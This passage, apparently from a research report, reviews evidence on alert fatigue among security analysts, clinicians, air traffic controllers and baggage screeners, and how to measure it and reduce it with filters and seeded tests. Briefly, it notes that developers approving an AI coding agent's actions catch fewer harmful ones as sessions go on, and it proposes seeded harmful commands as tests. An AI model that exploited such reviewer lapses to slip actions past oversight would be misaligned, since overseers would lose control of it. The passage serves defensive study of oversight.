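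Alert reviewers get patchy feedback, mostly about the alerts they escalate, so it is uncertain how well the figures from visual search apply to them. In the closest security experiment, Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock asked people to pick out malicious emails. Participants detected a smaller share of the malicious emails when these were rarer, but Layman and Roden note that the effect appeared only when 99% of the emails were harmless.

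Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) challenge the criterion account in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They compared how often people's minds wandered when 10% or 50% of searches contained a target, and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If they are right, asking reviewers to accept weaker evidence would help little, because a reviewer whose mind has wandered is not weighing the evidence.

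The effect has proved hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including having two people do the same search and forcing people to respond more slowly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that the only change that increased detection of rare targets was adding short bursts of searches in which targets were common and people received feedback. The bursts also increased false positives, as one would expect if they had made people more willing to report a target.

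### Decline over a watch

In 1943, British airborne radar operators were failing to notice German submarines, and the air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job in which people watched the hand of a clock for rare irregularities in its movement. The sessions lasted about two hours or more, and even highly motivated people could not stay attentive that long without making errors, according to *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance*. Psychologists call the fall in detection over time the vigilance decrement.

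Since the early 1960s, researchers have used signal detection theory to ask whether watchers become less able to distinguish targets, adopt a stricter criterion for reporting them, or both, as Klein and Feltmate (2025) explain in their review *The vigilance decrement*. *Beyond detection rate* criticises the many experiments that still record only the detection rate. Researchers also disagree about the cause. One group of theories, described in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, holds that watching is demanding and gradually uses up mental resources. Another possible cause is boredom, since a dull task leaves the mind free to wander.

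Reviewing alerts differs from Mackworth's task because his watchers had to notice a brief, unannounced signal, whereas analysts are notified of an alert, which usually stays in a queue until someone deals with it. An analyst is therefore unlikely to miss an alert by looking away for a second, but can still miss the signs of an attack inside it. Finding one real alert among hundreds of harmless ones is also a search for a rare target. Developers who approve an AI agent's actions also catch fewer harmful ones as a session goes on, which is consistent with a vigilance decrement.

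The timing of a reviewer's lapses could help to distinguish fatigue from distrust. If performance falls during each shift and recovers by the next morning, fatigue is the more likely cause, and shorter shifts or more breaks may be enough. Distrust of a monitor with a poor record should persist after a weekend off.

### Overload

Each alert takes time, so a reviewer who receives more alerts must either work longer or spend less time on each. In an eight-hour shift, an analyst can spend ten minutes on each of 48 alerts, but only one minute on each of 480. A minute may not be enough to look up the account's history, leaving the analyst to judge the alert from its title and severity. Doctors face similar time pressure. Newton and colleagues interviewed a doctor who dismissed a prompt about resuscitation that appeared when the doctor opened a patient's chart for another purpose.

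The study of 112 primary care clinicians by Ancker and colleagues, introduced in the first section, found that clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. About a quarter of the reminders a typical clinician received, and almost a third of the drug alerts, were repeats for the same patient within a year. Acceptance was 10% lower for every additional five percentage points of repeats among a clinician's reminders. At that rate, acceptance would be about a third lower for a clinician with 20 points more repeats than a colleague (0.9⁴ is 0.66).

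Some of these dismissals are probably justified. Clinicians overrode 88% of a reminder's repeats for the same patient when they had overridden the first one, compared with 52% when they had accepted it. A doctor who had a good reason to decline a test in March may well have the same reason in June. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they could not check more than a million alerts by hand. Removing repeats would save work whether or not the dismissals were justified, but it would not necessarily help clinicians judge the remaining alerts better.

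The study by Ancker and colleagues also does not rule out an effect of time pressure. It measured workload by each clinician's patients and visits per year. A clinician with many visits may work more days rather than see patients faster, and annual totals cannot show whether someone was running late when a reminder appeared. Because the study compared different clinicians, it does not show what would happen if one clinician received fewer reminders. Contrary to what alert fatigue would predict, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, perhaps because their patients had more complex illnesses.

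Clinicians accepted under 1% of drug alerts, too few to reveal much. Nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training who can prescribe) accepted 0.9% and physicians 0.2%, and a gap remained after adjusting for how ill the patients were. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely or have less training in pharmacology. Either explanation would attribute the gap to the reviewer's profession rather than to fatigue.

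The six new reminders in the same data showed little sign of desensitisation. If repetition alone weakened an alert, acceptance would start high and then decline. Only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, followed this pattern, and its acceptance probably fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then declined, and the remaining three had no clear trend.

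This is evidence against rapid desensitisation to a particular reminder, but it comes from only six reminders. The clinicians were also using a system that already had more than 90 others. They may have grown used to reminders in general before the new ones arrived, and Ancker and colleagues acknowledge that this heavy exposure could have hidden any desensitisation to a particular reminder.

Other studies that Ancker and colleagues cite give mixed support for overload. In a trial of public health messages, each additional message per week cut the odds that recipients remembered the content by 41%. After a children's hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, the share of alerts its pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%, though this may only mean that the remaining alerts were better. In a study of warnings about the blood thinner warfarin, the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides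 was the number of less important alerts appearing at the same time. This result is more informative because reviewers had judged whether the overrides were inappropriate. The review by van der Sijs and colleagues, however, found no evidence of a relationship between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode.

### An experiment with intrusion alerts

Outside the laboratory, a monitor with a higher share of false alarms usually raises more alerts too, so the effects of lost trust, the rarity of true alerts and overload are hard to separate. Layman and Roden held the number of alerts constant and varied only the share that were false. They recruited 52 volunteers at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, most of them students, to play a junior security analyst. Every alert concerned "impossible travel", meaning logins to one account from two cities too far apart to travel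 between in the time between logins. An attacker might have stolen the password, or the user might have been on a virtual private network, which can make a login appear to come from another place.

Each participant saw the two cities, the time between logins, the number of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user had a private network. A written guide explained how to weigh these facts and listed typical travel times. After five training alerts, participants decided whether to escalate each of 50 alerts to a senior analyst. The researchers did not tell them how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right. To check attention, the researchers also inserted two fake alerts with instructions for which button to press, and excluded one participant who failed.

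| Measure | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 25 | 26 |
| Real and false alerts shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Detection rate, median (mean) | 83% (78%) | 86% (69%) |
| Precision of escalations, median (mean) | 80% (80%) | 33% (42%) |
| Time for all alerts, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Time per alert, mean | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements, mean | 75% | 76% |

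Layman and Roden found statistically significant differences in precision and time, but not in detection rate. The drop in precision does not support their conclusion that cutting the false alarm share to 50% would make analysts considerably more accurate, because it largely follows from the base-rate arithmetic in the previous section. The averages in the table imply that the 50% group wrongly escalated about 28% of the false alerts it saw, compared with about 23% in the 86% group. If the 86% group had judged alerts exactly as the 50% group did, its precision would have been about 31%, close to the median it achieved. The participants who saw more false alarms were about as good at telling real alerts from false ones, but their precision was lower because they had more false alerts to get wrong.

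The extra time is harder to explain by arithmetic, and it fits the experiments in which people who could check an unreliable alarm did so more carefully. One participant in the 86% group reported escalating more alerts than seemed necessary so as not to miss a threat. But the two groups also contained different kinds of people. The published paper describes the assignment as random, but *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, 2019), the master's thesis for which the experiment was run, reports that a mistake in handing out login slips put all 20 students from one security course into the 50% group. Most of the people who volunteered individually, rather than through a course, were in the 86% group. These individual volunteers took 23.6 minutes on average, compared with 16.7 for all participants, so motivation could account for some or all of the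 difference in time.

The thesis also gives the higher false alarm share as 96%, not 86%. This is not a typo, because the thesis describes that group as seeing two real alerts and 48 false ones. It is still the same experiment, and the average times for each group match in both accounts. The researchers most likely revised their answer key, since the thesis describes a pool of 25 real and 48 false alerts, while the dataset that Roden and Layman (2020) published with *Cry Wolf* contains 30 real and 43 false ones. Under the later key, seven of the group's 50 alerts were real and 86% were false, so 86% is the figure to use.

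The change reversed the result for detection. Under the old key, the group with more false alarms caught 98% of real alerts on average and the other group caught 84%. Roden inferred that constant exposure to harmless activity had made analysts better at spotting anything unusual. Under the new key, the group with more false alarms averaged 69% and the other group 78%. One group had so few real alerts that reclassifying a handful made false alarms appear to harm detection rather than help it, and we can't tell from the experiment which result is right.

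It also tested only some of the mechanisms. The session was too short to show the effects of months of false alarms, and participants had no time limit, so overload was unlikely. The lack of feedback may have prevented a strong low-prevalence effect. Participants made decisions faster as the session went on, which could reflect practice or fatigue.

### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

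The best evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control, where software sends the controller a conflict alert when two aircraft appear set to pass too close together. Investigators had partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for some collisions. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar records of 495 conflict alerts from US control centres. They established whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course, and how quickly.

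Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no sign that the additional unanswered alerts were true ones, and responses were no slower. If false alarms had eroded trust, these controllers should have ignored more true alerts or responded later. A companion paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), reports that more false alerts were not associated with more cases of aircraft actually coming too close.

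The records suggest an explanation, since controllers often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded. They watch the aircraft on radar throughout, so they can see a conflict developing and can tell when an alert is false. A reviewer who has only the alert must judge it by the monitor's past record, and a poor record is a good reason to doubt it.

Independent access to the evidence also helps explain why the controllers' results differed from those of the students in the gauge experiment. In that experiment, 44% of alarms were false (32 of 72), almost the same share as in air traffic control, so that share alone cannot explain the difference. The students could see the gauge too, but reading it took mental arithmetic and drew them away from the joystick task. Controllers are trained to read radar, and watching it is their main job. Access to the evidence probably protects a reviewer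 from the effects of false alarms only if checking it is quick. Wickens and colleagues found that when the paths of two aircraft were hard to visualise, controllers depended more on the system to warn them but complied less with its alerts.

Driving experiments suggest something similar, since drivers can usually see the road for themselves. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver* reports that participants ignored warning sounds at both higher and lower levels of system reliability. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about as often however many false alarms they heard, although other studies found that false alarms reduced compliance or delayed responses. In one study, drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system coped better when it missed a hazard.

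Whether people can see why an alarm was false may also matter. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, use "false alarm" to mean a random activation that corresponds to no threat and that the driver cannot interpret. By contrast, if an air traffic controller has already told two converging aircraft to turn, a conflict alert for them is unnecessary but easy to understand, so it gives the controller no reason to think the software is broken.

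A doctor or security analyst usually has less of this protection. The evidence may be several screens away in the patient's record or spread across the logs of different tools, and the alert is often the first sign that anything needs checking. The air traffic study also compared centres rather than assigning false alarm shares at random, and none of its centres had a share close to those common in security. Some air traffic systems do have shares that high. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts from a West African system as false. Controllers who keep responding when half their alerts are false might not respond when nearly all are.

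## How alert fatigue is measured

Most studies of alert fatigue measure it indirectly, by counting alerts or calculating the share that people override, and treat the result as a sign of fatigue. Ray and colleagues searched three medical databases, up to 2024, for systematic reviews of alerts that clinicians were free to accept or dismiss. They expected the reviews to state how to tell whether alert fatigue was present, but only one did, so they widened their project to cover any figure about the number of alerts, their accuracy or people's responses to them.

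Of the 22 included reviews, 12 reported the number of alerts, ten the override rate and ten the acceptance rate. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate. The only operational definition of alert fatigue, from a 2017 review by Kane-Gill and colleagues, was the number of alerts. That review also suggested a better measure for future studies, which combines the rate of inappropriate overrides with separate evidence that people are mentally overloaded or desensitised.

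Ray and colleagues recommend a similar measure, a sustained fall in appropriate responses from a baseline. They would first account for other influences on how people respond, and the fall must be sustained because a busy season can also lower the rate temporarily. A larger fall would indicate more severe fatigue. They call the proposal hypothetical. To test it, researchers would need to check whether such falls are steeper where alerts are more numerous or less relevant, or where clinicians show signs of overload or distrust.

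### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose two hospital wards each receive 1,000 alerts, of which 50 warrant action. Staff on each ward override 900 alerts and act on the other 100.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted alerts that staff acted on | 50 | 25 |
| Warranted alerts that staff overrode | 0 | 25 |
| Unwarranted alerts that staff acted on | 50 | 75 |
| Unwarranted alerts that staff overrode | 900 | 875 |
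| Override rate | 90% | 90% |
| Appropriate responses to warranted alerts | 100% | 50% |
| Appropriate responses to all alerts | 95% | 90% |

Staff on ward B dismiss half the alerts that matter, yet both wards have the same override rate. Two measures that seem more careful also differ little between the wards. Experts who checked every override on ward B would judge 97% of them appropriate (875 of 900), and 90% of all responses there were appropriate. Both figures are high because most of the responses they count are correct dismissals of useless alerts. The measure that Ray and colleagues propose would have the same weakness unless researchers calculated it separately for alerts that warranted action.

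Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, found almost this pattern in a Seoul emergency department. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed patients' records for 382 alerts about drug orders and judged 92.4% of the doctors' responses appropriate. But only 28 of the alerts had warranted action, and doctors had responded appropriately to 13 of those (46%).

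The study also shows how much an override rate depends on how researchers count. According to the hospital's computer log, doctors had not overridden 182 of the 382 alerts. But in the patients' records, researchers could see that doctors had often cancelled an order after the alert and then placed it again within 48 hours, so at least 155 of the 182 were overrides in practice. An earlier study by the same team, based on logs alone, reported an override rate of 61.9%, compared with 92.9% in this one. Counting methods do not explain the whole difference, because Park and colleagues chose alerts that doctors often overrode, and the hospital had also changed its drug database.

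Direct observation avoids the problem with logs, but only on a small scale. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital and saw them override 69% of 199 alerts. Prescribers may read alerts more carefully when a researcher is watching.

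### What experts find when they check overrides

In the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. The override rate is a poor guide to whether those overrides were appropriate, and one of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues, shows this most clearly. Outpatient clinicians overrode similar shares of drug allergy alerts (77%) and alerts related to kidney function (78%), but expert reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney ones.

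The experts usually work from patients' records. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, researchers sampled 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, giving extra weight to clinicians who overrode often. One researcher extracted the relevant facts, a physician judged each override against written criteria, and a third person settled disagreements. Agreement was very high, with a kappa of 0.93, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

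Poly and colleagues report kappas of 0.79 to 0.97 for such reviews. High agreement means the criteria are clear, but they may still be wrong, and two pharmacists can agree about a patient whom the prescribing doctor knew better. Agreement was lower in the Seoul study, with a kappa of 0.47 for whether an alert was relevant and 0.28 for whether the doctor's response was appropriate, so another panel might well have reached a figure other than 13 out of 28.

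Results also depend on the sample. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers drug interaction alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and examined eight overrides from each. They judged 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate. Many of the rest put patients at risk of dangerously low blood pressure, heart damage or serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to certain drugs. These results may not hold for clinicians who override alerts less often. A review of overrides alone also cannot show what share of warranted alerts people acted on, because that calculation requires data on accepted alerts.

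Even an override rate close to 100% can have a cause other than alert fatigue. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, studied 101,492 drug allergy alerts at a large hospital in Alabama in 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of all the alerts and 98.5% of those where the recorded allergic reaction was potentially life-threatening. Such uniformly high rates point to fatigue by the test that Ray and colleagues suggest, and some physicians at the hospital said informally that they picked a meaningless reason just to get past the alert.

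But most of these allergy alerts may have been useless. About 90% concerned a different drug from the one in the patient's allergy record, usually a related one. In 52% of cases, the patient had already received the prescribed drug after staff recorded the allergy. If nearly every alert is a false positive, a careful doctor will override alerts at almost the same rate as one who never reads them. Masud and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the overriding was automatic.

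### Counts, times and questionnaires

The number of alerts per shift measures a reviewer's workload, but not how well the reviewer copes. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* compared the 19 weeks before and after the redesign of an on-screen advisory. Alerts rose from 1.12 to 4.92 per patient, but clinicians clicked the advisory's link 0.67 times per patient in both periods. Clicks per alert therefore fell from about 0.60 to 0.14, which would look like a sharp drop in attention without the per-patient count.

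Counts are also hard to interpret when they mix different signals. Xie and colleagues recommend measuring software alerts separately from bedside alarms because staff respond to them differently.

Response time shows how quickly people notice an alert or deal with it. *Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* reports how long 12 intensive care clinicians took to acknowledge sepsis alerts, including simulated ones sent as text pages. An acknowledgement proves only that the clinician noticed the alert. Decision time is also hard to interpret, because a dismissal within two seconds may come from habit or from long experience. In Layman and Roden's intrusion experiment, the group with more false alarms took longer per alert but judged about as well as the other group. A SOC should also measure queue time, which depends heavily on staffing, separately from the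 time an analyst spends on the alert.

Besides the analysts' false positive rate, Ndichu and colleagues use two measures to judge whether a SOC has alert fatigue, and they give a formula for each. The uninvestigated rate is simple to calculate:

uninvestigated rate = alerts with no decision / all alerts

If a team receives 400 alerts in a shift and leaves 60 without a decision, the rate is 15%. The decline in decision quality compares an analyst's accuracy at the start of a shift with accuracy t hours later:

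ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t)

Q is the share of alerts that the analyst classifies correctly. If an analyst classifies 90% of alerts correctly at the start and 78% after seven hours, the decline is 12 percentage points. Ndichu and colleagues cite analysts' perceptions and practitioners' reports, rather than measurements, as evidence that such declines occur.

All three measures can miss the worst kind of fatigue. Suppose 1% of alerts are real, and a fresh analyst catches 90% of those and wrongly escalates 10% of the harmless ones. The analyst's accuracy is 90%. Later in the shift, the analyst closes every alert as harmless without reading it. Accuracy rises to 99%, so ΔQ is minus 9 points, which looks like an improvement. The uninvestigated rate is zero because every alert has a decision, and the analyst's false positive rate is also zero. The problem is visible only in the detection rate, which has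 dropped from 90% to zero. Measuring from the start of each shift also hides any slow decline over months, because Q(0) would fall too.

Questionnaires can record what logs cannot, such as whether people read the alerts they dismiss. For *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) surveyed physicians and dentists at a Japanese university hospital. Of the 150 respondents who prescribed drugs, 81% said there were too many alerts, 68% felt they were losing attention to individual alerts, and 55% admitted sometimes dismissing alerts without examining them. Yet 51% agreed that the number and content of the alerts were appropriate for them, which is hard to reconcile with the first answer. Only a quarter of those invited responded, and people annoyed by alerts may have been more likely to do so.

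Ndichu and colleagues recommend NASA-TLX for studies of AI assistants in SOCs. On this standard questionnaire, people rate the mental demand, time pressure and effort of a task. Its workload score can miss alert fatigue, because someone who has given up on alerts can have a lower workload than someone who checks each one carefully. Asking people about fatigue directly can miss it too. One doctor told Newton and colleagues that co-workers did not rely on the hospital's ineffective alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

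Memory tests are more direct. *Public health communications and alert fatigue* tested whether health care providers could recall a message they had received. As the previous section reported, the odds of recall fell 41% for each additional message per week, though the estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 13% to 61%). Forgetting a message is also different from dismissing an alert that required immediate action.

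### Designing a seeded test

In a seeded test, the organisation places prepared cases in the normal queue at unpredictable times. It records what the reviewer does, stops the case before it can cause harm, and tells the reviewer afterwards. In a SOC, the seeded case might be a staged theft of files. For an AI coding agent, it might be a harmful command that the software blocks even if the developer approves it. A later section describes a test on 1,053 developers that used this approach. Hospitals need more caution, because a false alert about a real patient could divert staff from someone who needs them.

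A test of alert fatigue should include harmless cases as well as real problems. Otherwise a reviewer who flags everything would get a perfect score, and researchers couldn't tell whether a reviewer who flags fewer problems has become worse at telling the two apart (a lower d′) or less willing to flag (a stricter criterion).

A reliable result also takes more cases than one might expect. If a reviewer catches a share p of n seeded cases, the standard error of that share is

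√[p(1 − p) / n]

and a rough 95% margin of error is twice as large. For a reviewer who catches 90%, the margin is about 19 percentage points with ten cases and 6 points with 100. At one case a day, a SOC would need 100 working days to measure one analyst that precisely.

Adding more tests per day would speed this up, but it would also make bad cases more common. The analyst in the first section would see a real attack about once every 100 working days. One seeded attack a day would make apparent attacks about 100 times as common for that analyst. Pooling results across a team lets each analyst get fewer tests, but it hides differences between analysts.

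### Fatigue or a change in the alerts?

The override rate can rise because alerts get worse, even if staff are just as attentive. Suppose a ward receives 1,000 alerts a month, and staff correctly act on 200 and override the other 800. The hospital then adds a rule that produces 1,000 more alerts a month, all useless, and staff correctly override them. The override rate rises from 80% to 90%, although every response was right. Removing useless alerts can likewise lower the rate without staff becoming more attentive.

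Seeded cases help because the organisation can keep their mix the same while ordinary alerts change. It first measures a baseline, then repeats the test with the same proportions of bad and harmless cases and of easy and difficult ones. A harder mix would lower the score, which could be mistaken for fatigue. Reusing identical cases would raise the score because reviewers would remember them, so the organisation needs a large pool of cases of known difficulty.

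A comparison group controls for other changes that happen at the same time. For example, a SOC could double the alerts that one team receives and leave a second team's load unchanged.

| Share of seeded attacks caught | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team with twice as many alerts | 90% | 72% | 18 points |
| Team with an unchanged load | 88% | 84% | 4 points |

The second team's detection may have fallen because of a busy season, staff shortages or slightly harder test cases. Subtracting that fall leaves 14 points, which the SOC can attribute to the extra alerts if the two teams would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Random assignment of the teams makes that assumption safer. The 14-point difference could still reflect overload rather than fatigue, and overload is the better explanation if detection recovers as soon as the load returns to normal.

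Takizawa and colleagues had a baseline but no comparison group. Their hospital removed two kinds of alert, which had interrupted doctors about 13,000 times a month, and they tracked prescribing for 12 months before and after the removal. One had warned about prescriptions with seven or more drugs, and the share of such prescriptions rose by about half a percentage point. The other had flagged "powerful drugs", and prescribing of those drugs gradually declined. These small changes suggest that the alerts had little influence on prescribing, but they do not show whether doctors paid more attention to the remaining alerts.

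A baseline can also be measured too late. Staff who have used a poor system for ten years may already dismiss most alerts unread. Their detection rate would then be low but steady, so the fatigue would not show up as a decline. An organisation in this position could send fewer alerts to a randomly chosen half of its reviewers and see whether they begin to catch more of the seeded cases than the other half.

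### Reviewers who expect tests

One objection to seeded tests is that reviewers who know about them will behave differently. Airport security has dealt with this problem the longest. Many countries require threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports the threat, the software immediately shows a message that it was a test. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who miss too many of these images must retrain and pass an exam before returning to work.

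Some of the fake threat images are easy to recognise. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners at a European airport rated 600 test images and considered 34% unrealistic. In some, the object appeared to pass through another item, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, it lay where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in a tray, but 8% for bags and suitcases.

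Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the fake threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real ones they would catch. They still consider the scores suitable for comparing screeners, because people who do better on the fakes also do better on a certification test. Tracking fatigue requires comparing the same person's scores over time, which still works if the overstatement stays constant. But if screeners gradually learn what the fakes look like, the overstatement grows, and their scores can stay level while they miss more real threats.

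Even perfectly realistic tests can change a reviewer's behaviour. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, students searched screens of letters for rare targets. The researchers mixed in extra screens that always contained a target and revealed its position after the student answered. In one experiment, the extra screens raised detection on the ordinary screens from 68% to 76%, with no significant change in false positives. Eye tracking showed fewer misses in which the student never looked directly at the target. The researchers concluded that students searched better because targets seemed more common, and not just because of the feedback.

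That is a welcome side effect for an organisation that wants to catch more attacks, but it means that a seeded test measures reviewers who are more alert than they would be without it. The size of the effect in the workplace is unknown, because about one in four of the screens the students saw was a test, far more than an analyst would see. Keeping the test frequency constant should at least stop the effect from changing between the baseline and later measurements.

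The benefit was also narrow. When students searched for two letters and the added screens contained only one, they got no better at finding the other. If the same holds for security alerts, a SOC that added only staged data thefts to its alerts could score well while its analysts kept missing stolen passwords.

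## Filtering, ranking and grouping alerts before a person sees them

A team can reduce its reviewers' load without changing the monitor by placing a second model between the monitor and the reviewers. This model can suppress alerts that are probably harmless, rank alerts so that reviewers see the most important first, or group related alerts so that one judgement covers many. All three methods save time but can hide a real case. Researchers have measured the time saved much better than the effect on how many real cases people catch.

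### How a suppression filter works

A suppression filter learns from alerts that people have already judged. The team describes each past alert by features such as its type, its severity, the time since the last similar alert and the importance of the machine involved. It labels the alert real or harmless, usually according to what the analyst did with it. A model trained on these examples then scores how likely each new alert is to be real, and the filter removes alerts that score below a threshold.

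The best threshold removes as many alerts as possible while keeping the share of real alerts lost within a set limit. Ndichu and colleagues put the typical limit in working systems at under 2%. Suppose a team tests its filter on 100,000 past alerts, of which 200 were real. With a 2% limit, the filter can remove at most four real alerts, so the team raises the threshold until any further increase would remove more than four. If 70,000 alerts score below that threshold, the filter removes 70% of all alerts, including four real ones. With only 200 real alerts in the test, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the true loss could be anywhere from almost zero to 4%.

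Because real alerts are so rare, a model can score well in training by labelling nearly everything harmless. To counter this, Ban and colleagues (2023), in *Breaking Alert Fatigue*, give errors on real alerts more weight. If a real alert has a weight of 1,000, missing it carries the same penalty as wrongly flagging 1,000 harmless ones. They built their filter for an organisation with more than 1,000 users and trained it to predict which alerts the security team would escalate, since confirmed emergencies were too rare to learn from. They also left out details such as network addresses and timestamps, which do not carry over to new attacks.

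The organisation's six intrusion detectors raised more than 130 million alerts in ten months of 2017. Ban and colleagues tested the filter on all 2,239 alerts they considered critical and a sample of about 670,000 others. It missed eight critical alerts, compared with 47 for the same kind of model without weights, and wrongly passed about seven harmless ones. Its precision was therefore 99.7%, but the sample contained only about one in 200 of the harmless alerts. At the same false positive rate, the full stream would have produced about 1,400 false alerts, lowering precision to about 60%. Even so, analysts would have had fewer than 4,000 alerts to check in ten months.

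That test mixed alerts from different dates, so the filter may have trained on other alerts from the same attacks it was tested on. In a more realistic second test, Ban and colleagues trained the filter on alerts from June 2021 to June 2022 and tested it on 2.2 million alerts from the next five months. It removed about 99% of them, including about 270 of the 25,591 critical ones (1.1%). The saving was smaller compared with the organisation's existing process, as the filter removed about half of the alerts that staff had already picked out for possible escalation.

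### When a filter raises total detection

Let h₀ be the share of real alerts that a reviewer catches without the filter. Let m be the share of real alerts that the filter loses, and h₁ the share of the remaining real alerts that the reviewer catches. Out of N real alerts, the reviewer catches N × h₀ without the filter and N × (1 − m) × h₁ with it. The filter therefore raises total detection only if

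h₁(1 − m) > h₀

If a filter loses 2% of real alerts but raises a reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 80%, the reviewer would catch about 15.7 of 20 real alerts (20 × 0.98 × 0.80), up from 10 without the filter. If the catch rate stayed at 50%, the reviewer would catch 9.8.

If a filter removes 2% of real alerts, a reviewer who used to catch 50% of them only has to catch just over 51% of those that remain to find as many as before. A reviewer who used to catch 99% can't make up the loss, because only 98% of real alerts now arrive.

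h₁ is likely to exceed h₀ because the reviewer has more time for each alert and real alerts make up a larger share of the queue, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. But the gain may be small. If 0.1% of alerts are real and a filter removes 90% of the harmless ones, only about 1% of the remaining alerts are real. At that prevalence, searchers in Wolfe's experiment still missed 30% of targets. If the organisation cuts staff because the queue is shorter, reviewers have no more time for each alert than before.

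Studies of filters usually report the share of alerts removed and the share of real alerts lost (m), but they rarely measure the share of the remaining real alerts that reviewers catch (h₁). Ban and colleagues could not measure h₁ because they used stored data and no reviewer worked through the filtered queue. *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (2025) describes a system that cut the alerts shown to analysts in a working SOC by 61% over six months, with a false negative rate of 1.36%. If that rate is m, analysts who caught 50% of real alerts before filtering would need to catch only 50.7% of the remaining ones for total detection to rise, but neither reported figure measures how many they caught.

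An organisation can fill this gap by sending its seeded test cases through both the filter and the reviewer. The share caught is then h₁(1 − m), which the organisation can compare directly with the share reviewers caught before.

### Ranking when time is short

Many SOCs cannot review every alert, and ranking determines which ones get attention first. *DEEPCASE* (Van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 Cisco survey in which organisations investigated only about half of their alerts.

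A sensible order for reviewing alerts depends on how likely each alert is to be real, how much harm missing it would cause, and how long it takes to check. Multiplying the probability by the harm and dividing by the minutes needed gives the expected harm avoided per minute of review. The numbers here are invented, and harm is on an arbitrary scale.

| Alert | Chance it is real | Harm if missed | Minutes to check | Expected harm avoided per minute |
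|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible theft of customer data | 2% | 100 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Suspected phishing email | 30% | 5 | 5 | 0.30 |
| Odd login to a payroll server | 10% | 50 | 40 | 0.125 |

An analyst with 15 minutes left should check the email and then the possible theft. Ranking by severity alone would put the email last.

Working systems estimate these quantities from the alert's severity, the importance of the machine, the user's past behaviour and reports of known threats. Ndichu and colleagues point out that an organisation without a good inventory of its machines is unlikely to benefit much. They also recommend judging a ranking by its top alerts, up to the number analysts can review in a day. Most studies instead report general classification accuracy, which doesn't show whether the real alerts were ranked near the top.

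Ranking deletes nothing, but an alert that nobody reaches is in effect suppressed. If 400 alerts arrive and analysts have time for 100, they never see the bottom 300. The share of real cases missed then depends on how busy the day is, with no set limit. Some systems both rank and suppress alerts. *That escalated quickly a model for alert prioritization* (2021), from the security company Sophos, describes a model that moves incidents requiring contact with a customer up the list and removes many false ones entirely.

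### Grouping and DeepCASE

The simplest form of grouping is throttling, in which repeats of the same event within a set period produce a single alert. Ban and colleagues use a stricter rule, combining alerts only if they are of the same type, between the same two machines, aimed at the same network service, and no more than two hours apart. Their filter and this grouping together reduced the number of alerts that staff had picked out for possible escalation by about 75%.

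Rules like this cannot recognise an attack made up of different events. Van Ede and colleagues give the example of a user who follows a link in a phishing email to a newly registered website. The user's computer then downloads a file from a server with an unverified certificate, runs a compressed program and starts contacting an outside server at regular intervals. Each event has a common innocent explanation, such as a start-up launching its site or a program checking for updates, but together they suggest an infected computer.

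The DeepCASE system groups events by what happened before them. For each event, it takes up to ten earlier events from the same device within the past day. A neural network learns to predict the event from the earlier ones and weights each earlier event by how much it helped. DeepCASE uses these weights to separate relevant history from unrelated activity on the same device. It doesn't use the prediction itself, because the event has already happened.

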